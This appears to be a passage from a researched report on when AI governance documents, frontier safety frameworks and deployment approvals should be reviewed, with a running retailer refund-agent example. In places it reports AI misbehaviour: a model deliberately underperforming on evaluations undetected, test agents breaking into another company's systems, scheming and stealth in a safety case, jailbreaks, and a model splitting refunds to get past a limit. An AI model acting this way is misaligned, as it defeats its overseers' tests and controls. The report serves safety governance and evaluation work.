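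*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared 3,602 instruction files with the code they described. It tracked 44,732 statements that gave the correct location of a file or folder when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, only 2.6% went out of date. Developers corrected or removed 61% of those, usually in the same change that moved the code. The others were still there a median of 59 days later. This suggests that developers mostly fix an outdated statement at once or leave it for a long time, so a scheduled review would be most useful for the ones they miss.

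The same study tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or an outside library. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. One project banned a software library that its code was using in 107 places. Some of the broken rules described the program that the team wanted to have, and an agent that reads both the rule and the code gets conflicting signals. No staleness condition can solve this problem, including an event-based trigger, because nothing has changed since the rule was written. The retailer should therefore check each sentence of its policy against what staff and software actually do on the day it adopts the policy.

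There are a few documented cases of minor harm. *Codified Context* (2026) describes two occasions when outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one, the agent calculated combat damage with a method the developers had abandoned. The code looked correct, and the error was found only in testing, during the same session. The project also has a program that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but the matching document hasn't. This is a good event-based trigger, but Zietsman's method wouldn't count it because it isn't written in the instruction file.

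Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* that a file can be out of date without affecting what the agent produces. They propose planting outdated references in some projects and comparing the agents' work, which would test for harm directly.

### What the standards ask of organisations

Companies rarely publish their internal AI policies, so the standards they follow are the next best evidence. These standards show what policy reviews a company is supposed to plan, but not whether its managers hold them.

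The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide from NIST, the American standards agency. In the provision GOVERN 1.5, NIST asks organisations to plan periodic reviews of their risk management process and its outcomes, decide how often to hold them and define who is responsible. This gives organisations that follow it a time-based trigger, but the provision includes no event-based trigger and no rule for the period before a review is finished.

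NIST also calls its framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews, including one with formal input from the AI community that it expects to hold by 2028. It is now revising the framework, and version 1.0 remains available. One reason for the revision is that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A list of triggers limited to new models and incidents would not have covered a political instruction like this one.

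ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has separate clauses on planning changes, internal audit and management review. According to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, the audit and management review are required. However, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so each organisation must work out the details of its own reviews.

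A NIST comparison matches GOVERN 1.5 with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment in the final draft of the ISO standard, but not with the clause on management review. On that reading, a company could hold a periodic review every year to check whether the AI system has become riskier, without checking whether its policy on the system still makes sense.

### Frontier safety frameworks

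The developers of the most capable models have gone further. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve provided for updates, but several made only a general promise. Meta, for example, expected to update its framework "in the future", and NVIDIA promised regular reviews. Five companies set a definite interval.

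The table compares the main types of document by what triggers a review of the document itself. The company entries are based on the passages about updating that METR quoted in December 2025, and some companies have since changed their frameworks.

| Document | Event-based trigger | Time-based trigger | Owner | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 AGENTS.md files | None | None | None | None |
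| NIST framework (GOVERN 1.5) | None | Organisation sets the interval | Organisation assigns roles | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation | Top management | None |
| G42 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Yearly external review | Governance board proposes changes, executives approve | None |
| Google DeepMind | Reason to think the framework inadequate or poorly followed | Yearly | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | None |
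| Amazon | "Significant technological developments" | Yearly | Not named | None |
| Microsoft | General promise to keep pace | Every six months | Chief Responsible AI Officer | None |
| OpenAI | None | Yearly | Internal safety group reviews changes | None |

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has the most complete rules for revising its framework. If one of its models reaches a capability threshold, the company must update the framework to define a more advanced threshold. Outsiders review the framework every year, and the company reviews it more often as models improve. Amazon's trigger is much weaker because it depends on significant developments, and staff could disagree about which ones qualify.

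### Testing the model and reviewing the document

Much of what these companies schedule is testing. Nine of the twelve frameworks cover when or how often the developer evaluates its models. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards, and the framework has worked as intended. But no test result can show that the framework requires the wrong tests. G42's initial list of dangerous abilities covers biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model could pass both sets of tests every month and still be dangerous in some other way, and the developer would have to review the framework to add the missing test.

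The retailer would have the same gap if its policy only required the IT lead to rerun the 300 refund cases after every model change. If the new model passed, the agent would keep running and nobody would review the other reasons behind the policy.

Zietsman claims more broadly that no current AI governance instrument has a complete staleness declaration (triggering events, an interval and a responsible person). The claim rests on the 34 files and an audit of published instruments in nine sectors, including aviation, finance and healthcare. The audit did not cover developers' own frameworks. G42's framework comes close to having all three parts and would surely earn at least half a point on Zietsman's scale. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe any criteria that trigger updates to their frameworks.

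The claim also depends on where a trigger has to be written. American rules on medical AI require manufacturers to define in advance which changes trigger a new submission. Zietsman acknowledges these rules but doesn't count them, because the triggers are in a separate plan rather than in the document that governs the system. That distinction seems too fine for most purposes, since the retailer's customers would be just as well protected if it kept its triggers in a separate change procedure that staff followed.

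Zietsman's claim about expiry in the strict sense is better supported. In the passages METR quotes, most companies promise to review or update their frameworks, but none says its framework will lapse if a review is late. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a deployment, but these apply when a model is too dangerous for the available safeguards, not when the framework is overdue for review. If G42 missed its yearly review, the old framework would stay in force, and the company could keep approving models under it.

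## How large a gain in model capability should trigger re-evaluation?

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to strengthen the safeguards. The developer has to test the model to know whether it has reached the threshold, but thorough tests take weeks, so the developer can't run them after every small improvement. It needs a separate trigger for starting the tests, and that trigger has to be well below the threshold, just as the retailer's trigger of 4% wrong proposals is below the 5% it can accept.

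### Why testing has to start early

Suppose a developer estimates that its next capability threshold is six times the level of the last model it tested, on some scale of ability. Its models improve fourfold every six months, or by a factor of about 1.26 a month, and a full round of tests takes a month. If testing starts at a fourfold gain, the newest model will be at about five times the old level when the results arrive (4 × 1.26 = 5.04), just short of the estimated threshold. But if the threshold was actually at four times the old level, the model had already reached it when testing began. To allow for an estimate that is 1.5 times too high, the developer would have to start testing at a gain of about 3.2 (6 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.5).

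Other people can also improve a model after the developer tests it. In version 2.2 of its framework (May 2025), Anthropic left a safety margin in case customers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data) or thieves improved a stolen copy in the following months.

The distance to the threshold is the hardest of these figures to obtain. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic asked for tests that could establish a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to do this, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence anyway. It dropped the figure from the next version.

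A developer that can't measure how close a model is to a capability threshold can test for an easier capability that the model would reach first. Two of the thresholds in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerned models that could automate AI research, which is hard to test directly. Anthropic therefore tested whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails these tasks is very unlikely to replace a researcher. Once a model succeeded, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold.

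The tests may still give no clear answer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period, even though nobody could show that its models were close to the threshold. This gives developers a reason to start testing early, because those that start late risk paying for safeguards they don't need.

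### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of other improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, had accumulated. If neither applied, no further testing was necessary. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive test at any time.

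In the comprehensive test, staff worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe and tested whether it had the necessary skills. They had to try hard to elicit those skills, including by using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them. They also forecast how the results might change before the next round. The testing and the decision would "ideally" take about a month.

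Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the baseline model with K times as much computation. To find K, the developer needs to know how scores rise with computation. Suppose each doubling of computation adds three points on a coding test. A new model that scores six points above the baseline has improved as much as it would from two doublings, so K = 2^(6/3) = 4. K is the same whether the developer used four times the computation or found a better algorithm.

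K depends heavily on the choice of test. Suppose the new model gains nine points in coding but only 1.5 in biology, and three points equal one doubling on both tests. Its effective compute has grown eightfold in coding and about 1.4-fold in biology. The average gain is 5.25 points, which gives K = 3.4, so the model would not trigger the fourfold rule, even though its coding gain alone would. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets, including coding and science, so it would have faced this problem. A separate trigger for each dangerous skill would avoid it.

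The measure also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from later training and the software around the model. Anthropic had no metric for these improvements, so it counted them in months. Under that rule, six months of improvements count the same regardless of how much they add to the model's capability.

A fourfold gain also doesn't correspond to any fixed increase in danger. It may leave a model as useless to a would-be poisoner as before, or enable it to complete an essential step it previously failed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In version 2.2, the company had already called effective compute an open research question and warned that it might choose another metric.

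### Small updates that add up

The baseline used to measure a gain can matter more than the size of gain that triggers re-evaluation. Suppose a developer releases three updates that multiply effective compute by 1.8, 1.5 and 1.6.

| Update | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the last fully tested model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Third | 1.6 | 4.32 |

Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.8. Under version 2.2, the third update triggers comprehensive testing because the developer measures gains from the last model that was comprehensively tested. If the developer compared each update with its predecessor, each would fall well short of the fourfold threshold. Ten updates would multiply effective compute by more than 350, and only the six-month rule would ever trigger comprehensive testing.

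Even with the right baseline, a developer can overshoot the threshold for a full test. A model at 3.9 times the baseline doesn't need one. If the next update multiplies that by 1.8, the model reaches about 7.0 times the baseline, beyond the sixfold distance in the earlier example. The developer can avoid this by measuring the model during training as well as at the end.

The permitted gain should also shrink as a model approaches a threshold, because a single fixed multiple is too cautious far from any threshold and may be reckless close to one. When a model tested just below a threshold, Anthropic allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training to less than a fourfold gain until stronger safeguards were ready.

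### From a number to a judgement

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule. On 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current framework. Under this version, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either by acting against its operators' intentions or by automating research.

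These rules determine when Anthropic must publish an analysis, though it may test its models more often. They set no numerical threshold for "significantly."

Judgement allows a company to account for uneven gains, such as the jump in coding that the average concealed, and for changes in use. For example, Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the model is only slightly better than the last one. A precise figure would also have suggested more knowledge than the company had, since it could not establish its old sixfold buffer.

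On the other hand, experts can honestly disagree about what is significant, but not about whether 4.32 is more than 4, so outsiders can't easily show that the company got it wrong when the test is significance. The deadline for internal models is also weaker than it looks, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic concludes that a model poses greater risks. Staff could argue about that for two months without the company missing the deadline.

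The baseline has become looser too. A system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, counts as a public analysis if it covers the relevant risks. If each of the three updates in the table came with such a card, Anthropic could compare each model with the one just before it and never find a significant gain. The public would still get some analysis each time, and the regular risk report would cover all three models within six months. The time-based trigger therefore covers much of the gradual improvement that the cumulative baseline used to cover.

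Anthropic was already relying on judgement before it rewrote the policy. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every future model that clearly surpassed Opus 4.5. A named model is a useful trigger when the threshold itself is hard to test, because comparing two models is easier than deciding whether either could replace a researcher.

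A company can combine a numerical threshold with judgement. In version 2.2, the officer could add a test that the fourfold rule didn't require, but the rule's text included no power to skip one. This seems better than using a number or judgement alone, because a mistaken judgement can only lead to unnecessary work.

Flexibility can also lead to more caution than the rules require. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause development or release in circumstances the policy doesn't list. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

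### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "critical capability level" for the minimum set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company sets an alert threshold below each level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. It can base the alert on test results, expert assessments and other information.

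This definition links the size of the buffer to the time between tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, and models gain about five points between assessments. An alert at 75 would barely be enough. If that gain rises to ten points, the framework allows the company to lower the alert to 70 or test twice as often.

The risk assessment rules in version 3.1, from April 2026, tie testing to stages of development rather than to a fixed number of months. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, although it may exempt low-risk deployments, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. It checks later versions more lightly after each round of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a model's skills and behaviour. This check considers factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks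 (standard sets of test tasks).

A later version of a model needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the company believes this could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For example, a model that has become much better at writing poetry would not need a full assessment for biological weapons. The second condition resembles the aviation test from DO-330, in which a change's effect on the original approval matters more than its size.

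Because both conditions must hold, the rule would miss a new version that was no more capable than the old one but more willing to help an attacker. The company would have to catch the problem in some other way, such as by monitoring the model after release.

When a model sets off an alert, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was set badly. But if staff raise the threshold after every alert, it no longer works as a warning, so the company should record its reasons for each change and have someone outside the model's team approve it.

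### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

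OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

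OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a firmer answer 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

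Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It produced one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Two days later, it released the model but restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

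The published evidence is strong but not quite conclusive on its own, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI gave details for only a few. Experts had to judge whether Astra's success on those few meant it could succeed on others. Designating Astra as Critical was a cautious way to resolve the doubt, since that designation brings stricter safeguards.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development, because the 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, raised this problem and objected that the framework says hardly anything about the tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest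 planned run for longer. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place, but the framework gives outsiders no standard to compare those requirements with.

These pauses also followed from an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI required its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations with tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Like Anthropic's promise about Opus 4.5, this trigger uses a named model as its reference point.

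The test results led OpenAI to reconsider its policy as well as the model. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because recent progress called for an approach beyond the existing one. A capability finding can therefore trigger a review of the policy itself, although the 2025 framework did not require a revision when a model reached the Critical level.

### Choosing what to measure

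Some laws use training compute as a cut-off because the developer knows the figure before testing the model. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine, but it misses better algorithms and much of the gain from post-training, so it is poor at showing whether an update matters.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but they have a ceiling. A model twice as good as Astra would have got the same perfect score on ExploitBench. A small replacement test is also imprecise. If a model solves 15 of 20 problems, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

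A model may also do worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it was able to do so undetected. If testers can't overcome this problem, the Preparedness Framework recommends assuming that the model has the highest level of ability it might plausibly have. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a low score is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

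Expert assessments came closest to the actual threshold in Astra's case because the experts worked on real, well-protected software. Such assessments are slow and hard to repeat, and another team might reach a different conclusion. They are most useful after a cheaper test has shown that a model warrants closer study.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better predictions. The model assigns each word in a sample a probability, given the words before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

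OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers can measure perplexity early in training, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score.

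Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at doing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

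These objections are stronger against a limit than against a trigger for testing. A company that reaches a limit has to stop, so it has more to gain from keeping the number within the limit than it would if it only had to run some tests. An unexpected fall in perplexity would be a good reason to test a model, but steady perplexity would not be a good reason to skip the tests, for much the same reason that effective compute needed a six-month rule beside it.

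A developer could also watch how fast its models are improving, but that evidence tends to arrive late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a leading indicator, an AI researcher with superhuman ability, and a lagging one. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If confirming that pace took four months, the models would already have made twenty months of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic's version 3.4 has a similar threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, which the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, which avoids some of the delay.

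The remaining option is a trigger that doesn't require measuring the gain. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, according to the Russian news report *Глава Anthropic предложил меры по сдерживанию темпов развития ИИ* (RBC, 2026). Nobody would have to decide whether the model was four times better or significantly better, but they would still have to decide when an update counts as a new model, and a company could try to avoid the pause by releasing many small updates.

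No measure is good enough to use alone, and the developers don't rely on just one. Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's framework both combine a quick check on many models with a thorough assessment of a few. The quick check should be sensitive, even if it often raises false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment.

### Setting a trigger without access to the model

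The retailer can't calculate effective compute or perplexity for its supplier's model, but its clause already requires a re-evaluation whenever the supplier announces a new model. The size of a change matters when the supplier doesn't announce it, and when the IT lead has to decide how much to test.

To detect silent changes, the clause uses the same 50 refund cases every Monday and counts six changed decisions as a change of model. The IT lead should compare each week's results with January's, not the previous week's. Suppose small updates change three decisions in February, two in March and three in April, all in different cases. No single update reaches six, but by April the agent decides eight of the 50 cases differently from the model that management approved.

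A language model can decide the same case differently from one run to the next without any update, so the IT lead also needs to know how often that happens. The IT lead could run the January model ten times on the same 50 cases and record its most common decision for each. If a single new run usually disagrees with that record in 4% of cases, the expected number of changes is two. Six or more changes would then occur by chance about once every 70 weeks. An update that affected 15% of decisions would produce six or more changes about 78% of the time. The retailer could use 100 cases to miss fewer changes.

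The 300 old refund cases can show whether a new model is worse, but they can't measure how much better it is. The January model got 98% of them right, so the test is near its ceiling, as ExploitBench was with Astra. The shop could add 40 difficult cases, chosen so that the January model gets about half of them right. If a new model then gets 30 right instead of 20, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

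Some of a retailer's safeguards may depend on things the old model couldn't do. For example, the old model may never have worked out that it could get around a 100-euro refund limit by splitting a 180-euro refund into two of 90. The IT lead can test the new model on such tasks in a copy of the shop's system that contains no real money. If it succeeds even once, the limit no longer works as management intended, and the policy needs re-evaluation. Failure is less informative, because even after twenty failures in a row, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

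The retailer can also use its supplier's assessments as a trigger. If the supplier announces that a model has reached a cybersecurity threshold, the IT lead should check what the model could access through the shop's systems, even if it handles refunds as before. The supplier's new safeguards may also call for re-evaluation. OpenAI warned that its monitoring of Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but the task would stop for businesses that connect to the model through their own software. A shop that does this needs to know what happens to a customer whose refund request is half finished.

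## How long should an approval last before it must be renewed?

The retailer's clause requires a re-evaluation by 1 January 2027 if nothing else triggers one sooner. A yearly interval is convenient because budgets are annual, but it is unrelated to how long a test of an AI agent stays informative. To choose a better interval, management needs to estimate how quickly its evidence becomes outdated and how the cost of a review compares with the harm it prevents.

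### Why evidence gets old

The evidence behind an approval can become outdated even if nobody changes the policy or the model, partly because attackers learn new ways to get past a model's safeguards, called jailbreaks. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block them. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also reported that experts needed forty times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

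In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and the estimates differed by more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. That figure depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a cheaper jailbreak published later would make it out of date even if the models hadn't changed.

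Ordinary users adapt too. Customers learn which stories persuade a chatbot, and insurance staff who have followed a system's recommendations for ten years may lose the independent judgement they need to check its work.

Tests also wear out once their questions are online, because later models may see the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra.

Finally, testers get better at drawing out what a model can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time. It will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. If testers later allow ten attempts and keep the best, it will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The model hasn't improved, but anyone who concluded from a failed first test that it couldn't do the task was wrong.

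### A threshold for confidence

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a rule for deciding whether the evidence is still good enough. An organisation should take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Here E is the available evidence, Conf(D | E) is the confidence, given E, that decision D is justified, and τ(D) is a threshold the organisation sets in advance. The threshold should be higher if a mistake would do more damage. Srivastava and Sah compare it to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard for the evidence and does not measure how likely the defendant is to have committed the crime.

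In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and both find it 94% accurate. The first introduced it through a randomised rollout, records when doctors overrule it and monitors it for drift. The second has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can justify continued use with much more confidence.

Srivastava and Sah don't specify how to calculate confidence, but they allow a Bayesian calculation. If the retailer's management treats all error rates as equally likely before the January test, six errors in 300 cases would make it 99% confident that the true rate is below 5%, and nine errors would make it 94% confident. With a threshold of 95%, the old model passes and the new one narrowly fails. Management has to set the threshold before it sees the results, because anyone who wants to keep the agent after nine errors will find 90% reasonable.

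Confidence also has to be calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 95% confidence should be right about 95% of the time. If only 65% are right, the organisation is overconfident, and the rule will let approvals last too long.

Under this rule, an approval can lapse even though the system has not got worse. As a rough model, Srivastava and Sah write confidence as Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀)), where Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of approval t₀ and λ is the rate of decay. The approval lasts for ln(Conf₀/τ)/λ years, where τ is the confidence threshold. If confidence starts at 95%, the threshold is 80% and λ is 0.2 a year, the approval lasts about ten months. If λ is 0.8, it lasts less than three months. Keeping λ at 0.2 but raising the threshold to 90% shortens the approval to about three months.

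Nobody knows λ. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to base renewal dates on measured decay, "not to calendar convention", but they offer no measured rates. They suggest that a stable classifier might keep its approval for years and an agent in a changing market for only weeks, which is plausible but is a guess. They also call the curve illustrative and expect real confidence to fall in jumps. The curve doesn't quite match their theory either, because it falls to zero, whereas they argue that confidence should fall to whatever level the organisation would have with no evidence.

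### DeepMind's safety case and its four months

It can be hard to say when an approval ends. In a safety case published in May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances, including whether it is being observed. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

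*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month review by six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week. The reviewers asked how long the safety case was meant to stay valid, and why. DeepMind had limited it to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable.

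The limit matters because DeepMind is working to add the abilities that its safety case rules out. An agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work on its own. Finding an unmonitored route takes creativity and planning, which customers also want. Deception requires understanding what other people believe, as does good conversation. If DeepMind's ordinary product work succeeds, it could therefore undermine the safety case, whereas an aircraft manufacturer isn't trying to make other aircraft less cooperative.

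Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the case to list the observed behaviour that would make it invalid. They also recommended measurable limits based on the model's version, capabilities and setting. For instance, the case could stop being valid once a successor passed any stealth test that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed.

A condition like this still needs to be paired with a date. The reviewers point out that stealth tests have a "finite shelf life" because a sufficiently stealthy model could defeat them. Once a model could do that, its failing a stealth test would no longer be evidence that it lacked stealth, and a trigger based on the test might never go off.

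Four months is also short compared with the time a review takes. If the reviewers had started on the day DeepMind published the case, they would have finished with one month of validity left. But they published their findings eleven months after the case appeared.

In DeepMind's defence, it may have meant the case only as research, which needs an expiry date less than an approval does. The reviewers had little contact with the company and couldn't tell whether it had used the case to approve a deployment. However, DeepMind cites the case in the model's official documentation, where readers could easily take it for a current assurance.

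### Safety cases that change after deployment

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, called for research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. One answer is to test continuously. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards and measures how long the team takes to get past them.

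That time goes into a model of the yearly risk. The model multiplies the expected number of attempts by the damage from a successful one and by the chance of success, which depends on how long attackers are willing to persist. Better safeguards make attacks take longer, which lowers their chance of success. The red team keeps working after release and collects new jailbreaks from the internet and black markets, as real attackers would, so the risk estimate rises as attackers learn.

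The imaginary developer allows itself one month to correct a problem. To check whether this is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. The risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because novices need time to carry out an attack. The developer must therefore always be able to show that the risk would stay acceptable for at least another month if the safeguards failed today.

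Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and that the simulation uses example values. They also leave open what to do about harms that an attacker could cause within days. But the principle that the time allowed for correcting a failure must be shorter than the time it takes to do serious damage is useful for any policy. If the retailer let its agent pay refunds directly, a month would be far too long.

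*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations that, like the retailer, can't freeze the version of the model they tested. For systems that keep changing, it proposes a template whose central claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The owner supports this claim with a record of how it controlled the change, a comparison with the previous version, and safety indicators that have stayed within limits set in advance. All the evidence is timestamped.

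The comparison in this template is too easy to pass, because the new version only has to show no statistically significant deterioration. On 300 refund cases, errors could rise from six to fourteen without reaching significance at the usual 5% level. The smaller the test, the more likely a bad update is to pass. Lee and colleagues use a better standard in another template, which requires the owner to show, with a stated level of confidence, that any deterioration is smaller than an agreed margin.

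Other researchers doubt that people can keep such documents up to date by hand. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that safety cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system and human-managed changes, while AI tools can now change systems quickly and also produce the evidence about them. Automation isn't yet a proven alternative. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) covers AI that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. It recommends running each update through a fixed set of tests and then trying it out without full authority. But it finds little direct evidence that continuously updated systems can be recertified automatically, and warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update". For now, people still have to review these systems periodically.

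### How much of the time is a policy stale?

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows the effect of different review intervals. Suppose that changes that invalidate the policy arrive at random, at an average rate of L a year, and that any one of them makes the policy stale until the next review. Suppose also that reviews happen every T years, take no time, and bring the policy fully up to date.

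The chance that no such change has arrived by time t after a review is e^(−Lt), so the policy is stale at that moment with probability 1 − e^(−Lt). The average over the whole interval is the share of time that the organisation spends on a stale policy:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−Lt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT)

Suppose there are two such changes a year, fewer than the retailer had in its first six months. The policy is then stale 57% of the time with yearly reviews, 37% with half-yearly reviews and 21% with quarterly ones.

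Event-based triggers make a bigger difference. If they catch 80% of changes immediately, only 0.4 changes a year wait for a scheduled review, and a policy with yearly reviews is stale 18% of the time, which is less than with quarterly reviews and no triggers. The 18% assumes that each early re-evaluation covers only the change that triggered it. If staff recheck every reason behind the policy, as the retailer's clause requires, they will also find earlier changes that the triggers missed, and the policy will be stale only about 11% of the time.

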